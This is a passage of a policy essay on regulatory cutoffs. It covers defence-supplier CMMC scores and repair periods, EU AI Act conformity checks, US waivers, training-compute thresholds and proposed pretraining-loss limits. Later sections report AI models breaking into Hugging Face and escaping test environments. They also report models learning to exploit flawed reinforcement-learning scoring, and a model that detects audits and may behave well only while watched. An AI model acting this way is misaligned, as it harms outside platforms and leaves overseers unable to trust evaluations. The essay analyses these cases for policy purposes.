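The supplier at 88 can win a contract and the supplier at 87 can't, even though they differ by one requirement that the department itself classifies as having only a limited or indirect effect on security. Cutoffs usually create arbitrary differences like this, and an allowance for repair only moves the problem from 110 to 88. The harm to the supplier at 87 depends on how soon it can try again. A supplier that assesses itself can close one gap and recalculate its score the same day, but one that needs an outside assessor may have to wait. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counts only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had not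 shown that they could meet demand.

The supplier at 105 has a far better score than the supplier at 88, but the department gives it no status because its single gap could let an intruder in. The department uses the total to check whether a supplier has few enough weaknesses, and the limit on individual gaps to check whether any of them is too dangerous to leave open for six months. With the total alone, the department would accept a supplier that did nearly everything right but let anyone log in.

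It is reasonable to make the supplier at 109 escort visitors before it gets a contract, even though the rule looks pedantic. Escorting visitors is also one of the 15 basic requirements of Level 1, which protects less sensitive information and permits no open gaps. The supplier can start escorting visitors right away, so it loses little by having to do so first.

The supplier without a security plan gets no score because the assessor has no reliable description of what to assess. The official reasons are "incomplete information" and noncompliance, since suppliers must have a plan. This supplier may protect its information as well as any other, but the assessor can't tell. For now, neither it nor the supplier at 87 gets a status. But the supplier at 87 knows what to fix, while the one without a plan could have many other gaps or none.

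The exception for encryption is also partly about evidence. Encryption without official validation may still be sound, but the supplier hasn't proved it through the approved process. A supplier that uses no encryption loses 5 points and cannot leave the gap open. The department seems more willing to accept doubt about whether an existing safeguard works than to accept having no safeguard.

Under the scoring rules, an assessor also counts a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the supplier has a suitable plan, reviews the problem and shows progress in correcting it. This is sensible when a software update briefly breaks a safeguard, but it also gives a supplier scoring 87 a reason to describe a long-standing gap as temporary.

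### The scheme in 2026

The scheme's second phase, due on 10 November 2026, was meant to have an outsider confirm many of these repairs. The department suspended it on 13 July. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force was to report within 60 days.

The Department of War's *About CMMC* confirms that suppliers still have to assess themselves and still have 180 days to close any gaps. The government does some assessments, but most suppliers also carry out the closing assessment themselves, so they decide whether their own gaps are closed.

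Suppliers have become less confident in their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. Their average score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate had fallen from 89 to 65 percent. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells help with compliance and benefits if suppliers feel unprepared. Still, an average of 51 is 37 points short of conditional status, so a supplier with an average score has much more to fix than a small shortfall.

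The law provides a partial substitute for outside assessors. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue a contractor that makes false statements to get paid. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension may increase the risk of such suits, because suppliers' own statements will face more scrutiny. That risk should deter a supplier from claiming a repair it never made. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, and a lawsuit years later does not recover stolen drawings.

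The department may also change the repair period. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force has outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists options that include different timelines for fixing certain gaps, clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had not approved any of them by the end of October.

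### Evidence, retraining and corrective action in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to meet a set of requirements rather than reach a score such as 88. Providers of most systems in areas like hiring check conformity themselves. Some other systems need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

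The European Commission's *Annex VII* treats missing evidence differently from defects. If the first set of documents is too thin to show whether a system conforms, a notified body may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests instead of refusing the system. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It can get access to the training and test data and, after exhausting all other reasonable means, to the trained model and its parameters.

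If the system does not conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. Annex VII has no equivalent of the 180 days. A certificate may carry conditions for its validity, such as limits on what it covers. But the notified body can issue a certificate only for a system that already conforms, so the conditions are poorly suited to listing unrepaired defects.

When the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data. Suppose the developer of the tumour program finds that hospital staff mislabelled 4 percent of its training scans. The developer could patch the program to correct the mistakes it knows about, but the bad labels may also have affected the program's results on scans that nobody has checked. Retraining deals with the cause, but it is expensive, and the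 rule makes no exception for a trivial fault in the data.

Providers get more leeway to fix problems once a system has a certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body that finds a certified system no longer meets the requirements sets a deadline for corrective action. If the provider doesn't take suitable action by then, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, taking proportionality into account. Providers can appeal.

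So a defect that keeps a new system off the market can leave an approved one on it while the provider makes repairs. Hospitals may already depend on the approved system, and switching it off suddenly could hurt patients, whereas nobody yet depends on the new one. But being allowed to stay on the market during repairs also makes an initial certificate more valuable, which is a reason to be careful about issuing it.

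None of this is routine yet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, after the European Commission found delays in designating the bodies that assess conformity and a lack of technical standards for those assessments.

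The amendment keeps the rules on further tests and retraining for regulated products, even though their assessors otherwise follow the procedures of medical-device or other product law. It also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for certain systems, close an investigation if the company offers commitments that would ensure compliance. These commitments become binding, and the office can reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company does what it promised, whereas a supplier that misses the American deadline loses its status.

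### Waivers in US federal agencies

US federal agencies may sometimes leave a shortfall unfixed. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which lists minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

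An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital might argue that switching off a program that warns of sepsis would endanger more patients than using it without a complete assessment.

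A waiver, unlike conditional approval, depends on the harm that compliance would cause, not on the size of the shortfall. A system that has skipped several important tests might therefore qualify when one that has skipped a single minor test may not. A waiver also doesn't necessarily set a deadline for the missing work, which makes sense when compliance would be harmful, since a deadline would only postpone the harm. But "critical operations" can be read broadly, and the officer who applies the phrase works for the agency that wants to keep the system running.

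### Why repair can be better than refusal

A regulator that refuses a program leaves patients with whatever they had before. In an invented example, 5,000 people with tumours will have scans during the six months that a repair would take. The program finds 89 percent of tumours, and doctors working without it find 84 percent. The clinics would find 4,450 tumours with conditional approval and 4,200 with refusal, so refusal would lead to 250 more missed tumours. A program exactly at the 90 percent cutoff would find 4,500, which is 50 more than this one. If the doctors already found 92 percent, conditional approval would instead lead to 150 more missed tumours than refusal. The program is one percentage point below the cutoff in both cases, so that distance does little to show which decision is better.

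Refusal also wastes what the regulator learned from a full assessment, including exactly where the program fails. If the developer has to start again, the assessor repeats much of its work to check one repair. The American scheme avoids this because the closing assessment covers only the requirements that were still open. The expense of starting again may decide whether small companies apply at all. CSIS distinguishes the costs of the assessment, preparing evidence for it and fixing problems, and a fresh application makes a company pay much of the first two again.

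The best argument for allowing repair may be that it encourages honesty. Suppose a supplier finds a one-point gap in its own security the day before it reports its score. If any gap means losing the contract, it has a strong reason not to look too closely. It has much less to lose by telling the truth if it can report the gap and take 180 days to close it. This matters most where applicants assess themselves, as American defence suppliers now do.

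The incentive works only for suppliers above 88, though. At 87, admitting one more gap changes nothing, but overlooking one is worth a contract.

### How repair periods go wrong

Applicants may stop improving once they reach the minimum score for entry. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a consultancy note, tells suppliers they need 88 points to post their own Level 2 result. Summit 7's *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox* describes 88 as the new floor. The official requirement is still 110, but suppliers have to reach only 88 before they can bid.

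In this scheme, however, the allowance came with a stricter entry requirement. Summit 7 points out that suppliers could previously post any score from −203 to 110, so a minimum of 88 shrinks the pool of eligible companies. A supplier can enter with 88 points but must reach 110 by the deadline to stay in. Without a deadline, an allowance would just be a lower cutoff, and applicants slightly below it could ask for an allowance of their own.

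Everything therefore depends on the deadline. A developer will repair a defect if the repair costs less than the loss it expects from ignoring it:

$$c < eV$$

where $c$ is the cost of the repair, $V$ the value of keeping the approval and $e$ the probability that the regulator really would end it. If the repair costs \$2 million and the approval is worth \$10 million, the developer repairs only if it thinks that probability is above 20 percent. Before the approval, that is easy to believe. Six months later, 300 hospitals may be using the program, and the developer can point out that withdrawing it would disrupt their work.

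As written, the American rule handles this well, because the conditional status expires automatically, so no official has to make the unpopular decision to end it. A supplier also gains no extra time by being slow, because its final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional one. If it uses all 180 days, it has about two and a half years left. In the EU, a notified body has to decide that a provider missed its deadline, and it may hesitate to do so.

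But governments also move their own deadlines. The Pentagon suspended its outside assessments four months before they were due, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements six days before the first were due to apply. A shortage of assessors or standards was among the reasons. An article in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon could not lawfully make such a substantive change by memorandum, without public consultation. An applicant who sees governments delay whole programmes may reasonably doubt that they will enforce a 180-day limit on one company.

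Some harm also occurs before the deadline and remains after the repair. If an intruder copies the drawings of a missile part on day 40 and the supplier closes the gap on day 41, the intruder still has the drawings. A patient whose tumour the program missed may no longer be curable when the repaired version arrives. The length of the repair period hardly matters in such cases, because the harm can occur in a single day.

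Small defects can also be more serious in combination. A supplier loses one point if it fails to protect its security logs from tampering, and one point if nobody gets an alert when logging stops. If only the alert is missing, the logs are still protected, and if only the protection is missing, staff may still notice when an intruder shuts logging down. With both gaps, an intruder can switch off logging and work unseen. The score falls by 2, the same as for two unrelated gaps, and a supplier can have 22 one-point gaps and still get a contract.

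### Conditions for allowing repair

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by allowing repair only for certain defects.

A shortfall should be fixable after the decision only if someone has measured it. If the developer bears the burden of proof, missing test evidence can't count as a small shortfall, because the actual shortfall might be forty points. The American scheme applies the same principle, so a supplier without a security plan can't get conditional status.

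The defect should also be minor, both in total and in its worst part. A score of 89 percent could mean that the program misses slightly too many tumours of every kind, or that it does well on common tumours but finds only 8 of the 20 most aggressive ones. The second program is dangerous for patients who need prompt treatment. A regulator therefore needs both a minimum score and a limit on individual failures, like the ban on leaving five-point gaps open. Because of measurement error, it should call the gap small only if it could also tolerate a true rate of about 87 percent.

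It is harder to judge whether defects are independent, because the scores rarely show this. An assessor can consider what would happen if every open defect caused a failure at once, and refuse combinations in which one defect removes the backup for another. For AI systems, this means testing the weaknesses together. For example, a program may be slightly weak on small tumours and on images from old machines. Clinics with old machines will sometimes scan patients with small tumours, and the program may be much worse on those scans than either result suggests.

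The consequences must be reversible as well. If software wrongly delays a refund, the government can pay it later with interest. The harm from a missed tumour may be permanent, but the regulator can sometimes prevent it by adding a temporary safeguard. If a radiologist also reads every scan during the repair period, they will usually catch a tumour that the program misses. This makes the program less useful for six months, which gives the developer a reason to finish the repair. Canada's scheme also gives credit for safeguards by lowering a project's score, but a temporary safeguard should end once the repair has worked.

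For the tumour program, these conditions lead to different answers for different defects.

| What the regulator finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| 89 percent overall, with no pattern in the misses | More scans, counted together with the old ones |
| Slightly weak on one brand of scanner, good on the rest | Approval for the other brands while the developer makes the repair |
| Slightly weak overall for a known reason, but better than current practice | Conditional approval, with a radiologist reading every scan |
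| No tests on children | Approval for adults only, and a request for tests |
| 8 of 20 aggressive tumours found | A repair and a retest before anyone uses it |
| Mislabelled training scans | Retraining and a new application |

Finally, the developer has to show that the repair works on new scans. It knows which 110 tumours the program missed. If it trains the program on those scans and the program learns to recognise 30 of them, the score on the old test rises to 92 percent, even if the program still finds only 89 percent of tumours in new patients. Testing on 1,000 new scans avoids this problem. Because the score on a new test depends partly on chance, the developer should aim somewhat above the cutoff. A repaired program that finds exactly 90 percent of tumours in the long run would fail about half the time, and one that finds 91 percent would still fail about one time in eight.

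The retest should cover more than the repair. Checking only the open items works for visitor escorts, because a supplier does not weaken its encryption by starting to escort visitors. In an AI system, however, fixing one fault can cause another. Training the tumour program to cope with scans from old machines could make it worse on scans from new ones, and a retest using only scans from old machines would miss that. The EU's rules require the notified body to assess any change that could affect whether a certified system still complies. A regulator that allows repairs should do the same, even though this makes them slower and more expensive.

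## Cutoffs on training compute and pretraining loss

Legislators mostly use training compute to decide which general-purpose models a rule covers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed cutoffs on pretraining loss to limit how capable new models may become. Developers can calculate both numbers without testing what a model can do, which is convenient but also means that a dangerous model can escape either cutoff.

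### Why laws count operations

A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous models has to pick them out before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best number for this first selection. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule usually ends up with a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a developer used without learning the developer's trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high cutoff spares most small developers.

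An Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching $10^{25}$ operations in a year would take about 1,000 of these chips, and reaching $10^{26}$ would take about 10,000. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

A developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the running time, or use a rule of thumb for language models:

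$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

It is hard to decide which training should count toward a compute cutoff. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When they wrote, later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was about 14 percent. Recounting every time somebody adjusts a model would also be impractical. The EU's AI Act instead suggests counting the compute for everything that improves a model before release, including generating synthetic training data.

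This choice can decide whether a model near a cutoff crosses it. Suppose pretraining takes $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If later training adds 1 percent, the total is $9.1 \times 10^{25}$, but if it adds 14 percent, the total is $1.03 \times 10^{26}$. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score, so a count that leaves it out is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

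### The EU's presumption at $10^{25}$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm to society) if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission when a model meets this condition or when it knows one will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

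A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model has unusual features that keep it from posing a systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The EU's cutoff of $10^{25}$ therefore mainly determines whether the provider has to show that its model poses no systemic risk or the Commission has to show that the model should be designated.

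The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow for some error in a provider's estimate, so a model reported below the cutoff may actually be above it. With a margin of 30 percent, for example, a model reported at $8 \times 10^{24}$ could have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. To be sure that a model was below the cutoff, a regulator would have to accept only reports under about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$.

Inaccurate counting matters less for training compute than for a test score. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows 30 percent in a little over two months, so a developer who understates its compute by that much mostly gains a short delay.

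### California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models starting at $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used the same cutoff for reports to the federal government. New York's RAISE Act also uses this cutoff, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's training figures.

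SB 53 counts compute from later training as well as pretraining, and it covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the cutoff. These companies must report critical safety incidents and may not punish whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above \$500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. But Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

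OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

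The compute cutoff was probably not the problem. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a software company during a test does not easily fit those categories. Lowering the cutoff would have placed more models under the same narrow reporting duty.

California's response goes well beyond the cutoff. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and two months later the state published their review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the review and lists its main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown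 in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face.

If every company had to meet a baseline, a model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations would be subject to at least some rules. The state would still need a way to decide which models justify the most expensive tests, and it could use training compute for that.

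Testing during development would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which can be much more capable than its products. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4.

### Claude models below California's cutoff

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than California's cutoff of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Some of the models below the cutoff advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not get below the cutoff by leaving those stages out.

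Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about $3 \times 10^{26}$. After the disclosure he revised two of his assumptions. He lowered the number of active parameters (those a model uses for any one token) from 650 to 450 billion, and the training text from 120 to 60 tokens per active parameter. By the rule of thumb, these changes take the estimate from

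$$6 \times (6.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

to

$$6 \times (4.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}$$

Both sets of assumptions are guesses, based partly on what Anthropic charges for its models. They give results on opposite sides of the cutoff, so a regulator without access to the developer's records could easily misclassify a model like this.

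"Most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov suspects that the largest Claude models did exceed $10^{26}$. Even one such model would make Anthropic a covered developer under SB 53. The duties attached to each model above the cutoff would still not apply to Anthropic's smaller models, however capable they were.

Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities more to better algorithms than to compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a law based on the operations used to train one model doesn't cover most of the experiments that made the training efficient.

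### Efficiency and avoidance look alike

Suppose two developers each plan a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The first finds a better mix of training data and gets the model it wanted with $0.9 \times 10^{26}$. The second looks for savings to get below the legal cutoff, settles on the same data mix, and also uses $0.9 \times 10^{26}$. An outsider sees two equally capable models trained with the same compute. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, but these two developers differ only in motive.

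Internal records, such as a plan that mentions the cutoff, could reveal the motive. An unusually large number of models just below the cutoff (bunching) could also reveal it.

The motive hardly matters for public safety, since both models can do the same damage, but it matters more to a regulator deciding what to change. If developers are getting more efficient, the regulator has to lower the cutoff or use another measure. If they are shifting work into activities that don't count toward the cutoff, such as buying synthetic data from someone else's model, a better definition of training compute might be enough.

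Nothing in Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it was trying to avoid the cutoff. Using less compute saves money whether or not a law exists. Many Claude models also used considerably less than $10^{26}$, and a company trying to escape a cutoff has little reason to go far below it, because the unused compute could have made its model better. Anthropic volunteered the information, and according to 机器之心, it had been asking since June 2026 for a cutoff of $10^{25}$ for large developers. That change would bring more of its own models under the rules.

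### The dispute over a cutoff of $10^{25}$

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a cutoff of $10^{25}$ would reach startups.

A rough calculation supports him on the number itself. Assuming A100 chips run at 40 percent of full speed and rent for \$1.50 an hour each, $10^{25}$ operations cost about \$33 million and $10^{26}$ about \$330 million. Newer chips should do the same work for less money. A startup with \$100 million from investors could cross the lower cutoff but not the higher one.

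Whether this would hurt the startup depends on the duties attached. Under a law built like SB 53, the startup would have to report serious incidents, but the duties for companies with over \$500 million in revenue would not apply. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, so Sacks's objection is strongest against a version that drops the revenue test. However, a revenue test could miss a well-funded company that trains a very capable model before it earns much.

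Lowering the cutoff would also work only for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a tenfold reduction in the cutoff buys

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years before models with that ability slip below it again. Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 were worth a factor of about three. If that happened every year, the lower cutoff would buy about 2.1 years. At a factor of six it would buy 1.3.

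By contrast, as chips get cheaper, more small companies cross any fixed cutoff, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it. They therefore recommend reviewing cutoffs regularly, but there is no formula for how legislators should weigh the two trends.

Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 how many models each of the two cutoffs would capture in later years. Such a forecast has to start from public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan reports have typically been too high for Claude. Anyone checking the forecast should therefore use developers' own figures where they exist, because outside estimates would repeat the error and could make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

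### Pachocki's proposal for limits on pretraining loss

Kaplan made his disclosure in reply to a proposal for a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers use such figures to agree on common limits.

During pretraining, a model sees a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the loss is

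$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$. OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for a model it had not released. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 and then 48 percent.

Pachocki argues that even these seemingly small steps matter, because better prediction is the main source of new and surprising abilities. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse. He proposes that developers commit not to go below an agreed loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's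 written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he named neither a first limit nor a start date.

A cutoff on pretraining loss would work in the opposite direction from the usual danger cutoff, because a lower loss means a more capable model. A developer would want to keep the loss just above the cutoff, and a guard band would also have to lie above it.

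The proposal addresses a weakness of capability tests, many of which have become too easy for the best models. Loss avoids this problem because no model comes close to predicting every token. It also reflects a broad range of skills, so it might give warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, when they can still stop.

There may be little time to agree on a cutoff. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the unreleased model's loss is OpenAI's current level and the faster pace continues, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching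 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half.

These figures deserve some caution. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

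### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. He illustrated this with OpenAI models' combined benchmark scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds an invented limit at 0.89.

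| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Under a limit at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but large-scale reinforcement learning made o1 far more capable. The 15.5-point gap between their scores is more than a year of frontier progress. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

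Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. A low loss is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is very capable, but a loss above the cutoff does not show that it is safe, because ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper bound.

How much would a limit slow progress, then? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the equation

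$$\text{index score} = a + bL + ct$$

where $L$ is the loss of the pretrained model and $t$ the release date. The coefficient $c$ shows how fast models improve when the loss stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. A cap on loss would therefore have left about 52 percent of the progress in place, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

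Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly to the leading companies, and he concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the models in his sample come from a period when developers could freely improve both pretraining and later training. Under a cap, they would move staff and chips from pretraining to later training. Even a 25% slowdown could be worth having if it gave researchers time to build better monitors.

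### Comparing loss between companies

A common limit on pretraining loss also requires developers to measure loss in the same unit. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Smaller tokens are each easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better.

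Suppose two models predict the same page of 6,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The first divides the page into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.77 per token, and the second divides it into 2,000, for a loss of 0.50. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.167 per character.

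Adjusting for tokens is simple, and several OpenAI employees said so in reply to such criticism, adding that they had not proposed a specific formula. Manheim's complaint is partly about good faith. He thinks a company that wants a shared rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are about a third of OpenAI's figures, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are better, because the two companies measured loss on different text and in different units. Only the shapes of their curves are comparable. To apply one limit to both, the companies would need to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training.

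The kind of text used to measure loss may not matter much. Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and got similar results with each. Results varied more between individual datasets, so a loss cutoff should be based on several.

### How easily developers could make loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise a model's measured loss without making the final product weaker. The developer could change how training slows down near the end, add a second training goal that slightly worsens the model's predictions, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to. Reinforcement learning would then restore whatever the customer cares about. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any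 other.

Such tricks would barely reduce a company's revenue, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. A company that wants to look weak on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection to Manheim's post. He expects that a developer could raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it wants.

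Manheim partly disagrees. He thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but concedes that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular dataset.

The disagreement may come down to whether developers would want their loss to look better or worse than it is. Making it look better would be difficult if the model is tested on text it has never seen, whereas a benchmark score can rise because the questions leaked. But under Pachocki's proposal a developer would want its loss to look worse, which is easy because a model can be made to predict badly. Manheim's point therefore supports publishing loss to track progress more than it supports a limit. How well a limit worked would depend largely on whether someone outside the company could inspect the training run.

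### Whether a limit would make training more dangerous

Kaplan's third objection is that if developers could not improve pretraining further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one of them is flawed, intensive training can teach a model to exploit the flaw, and the habit may carry over to other situations. Kaplan links some recently reported cases of misbehaviour to faulty environments.

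He also compared four models that went through the same later stages of training together, and found that those with stronger pretraining behaved better. Automated audits gave misalignment scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 to Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 to Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 to Opus 5.5 and 2.67 to Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. It comes from only four models, and Fable 5.2, which had the best score, also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. A model that detects an audit could behave well only during the audit. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of heavier reinforcement learning, because all four models went through the same later stages. To test Kaplan's claim more directly, Anthropic would have to start from one pretrained model and vary how much reinforcement learning it receives.

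OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too. Pachocki would rather not rely on that improvement until someone has built a replacement for today's monitors.

Stein-Perlman rejects the approach more broadly. Even if every developer respected a limit on its models, research on better algorithms would continue, and anyone who later ignored the limit or stole the results could advance very quickly. He would rather cap the compute that companies use. Compute has become a less reliable guide to what a finished model can do, but a cap would also restrict the experiments used to develop better algorithms. Cloud companies and chip owners can help verify the cap, whereas only the developer has a record of a model's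 pretraining loss until somebody else runs the test.

Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute and would keep it as an early warning, alongside other measures and independent verification. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. He would first stop all training until developers have agreed on the rules.

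## Score manipulation just beside a cutoff

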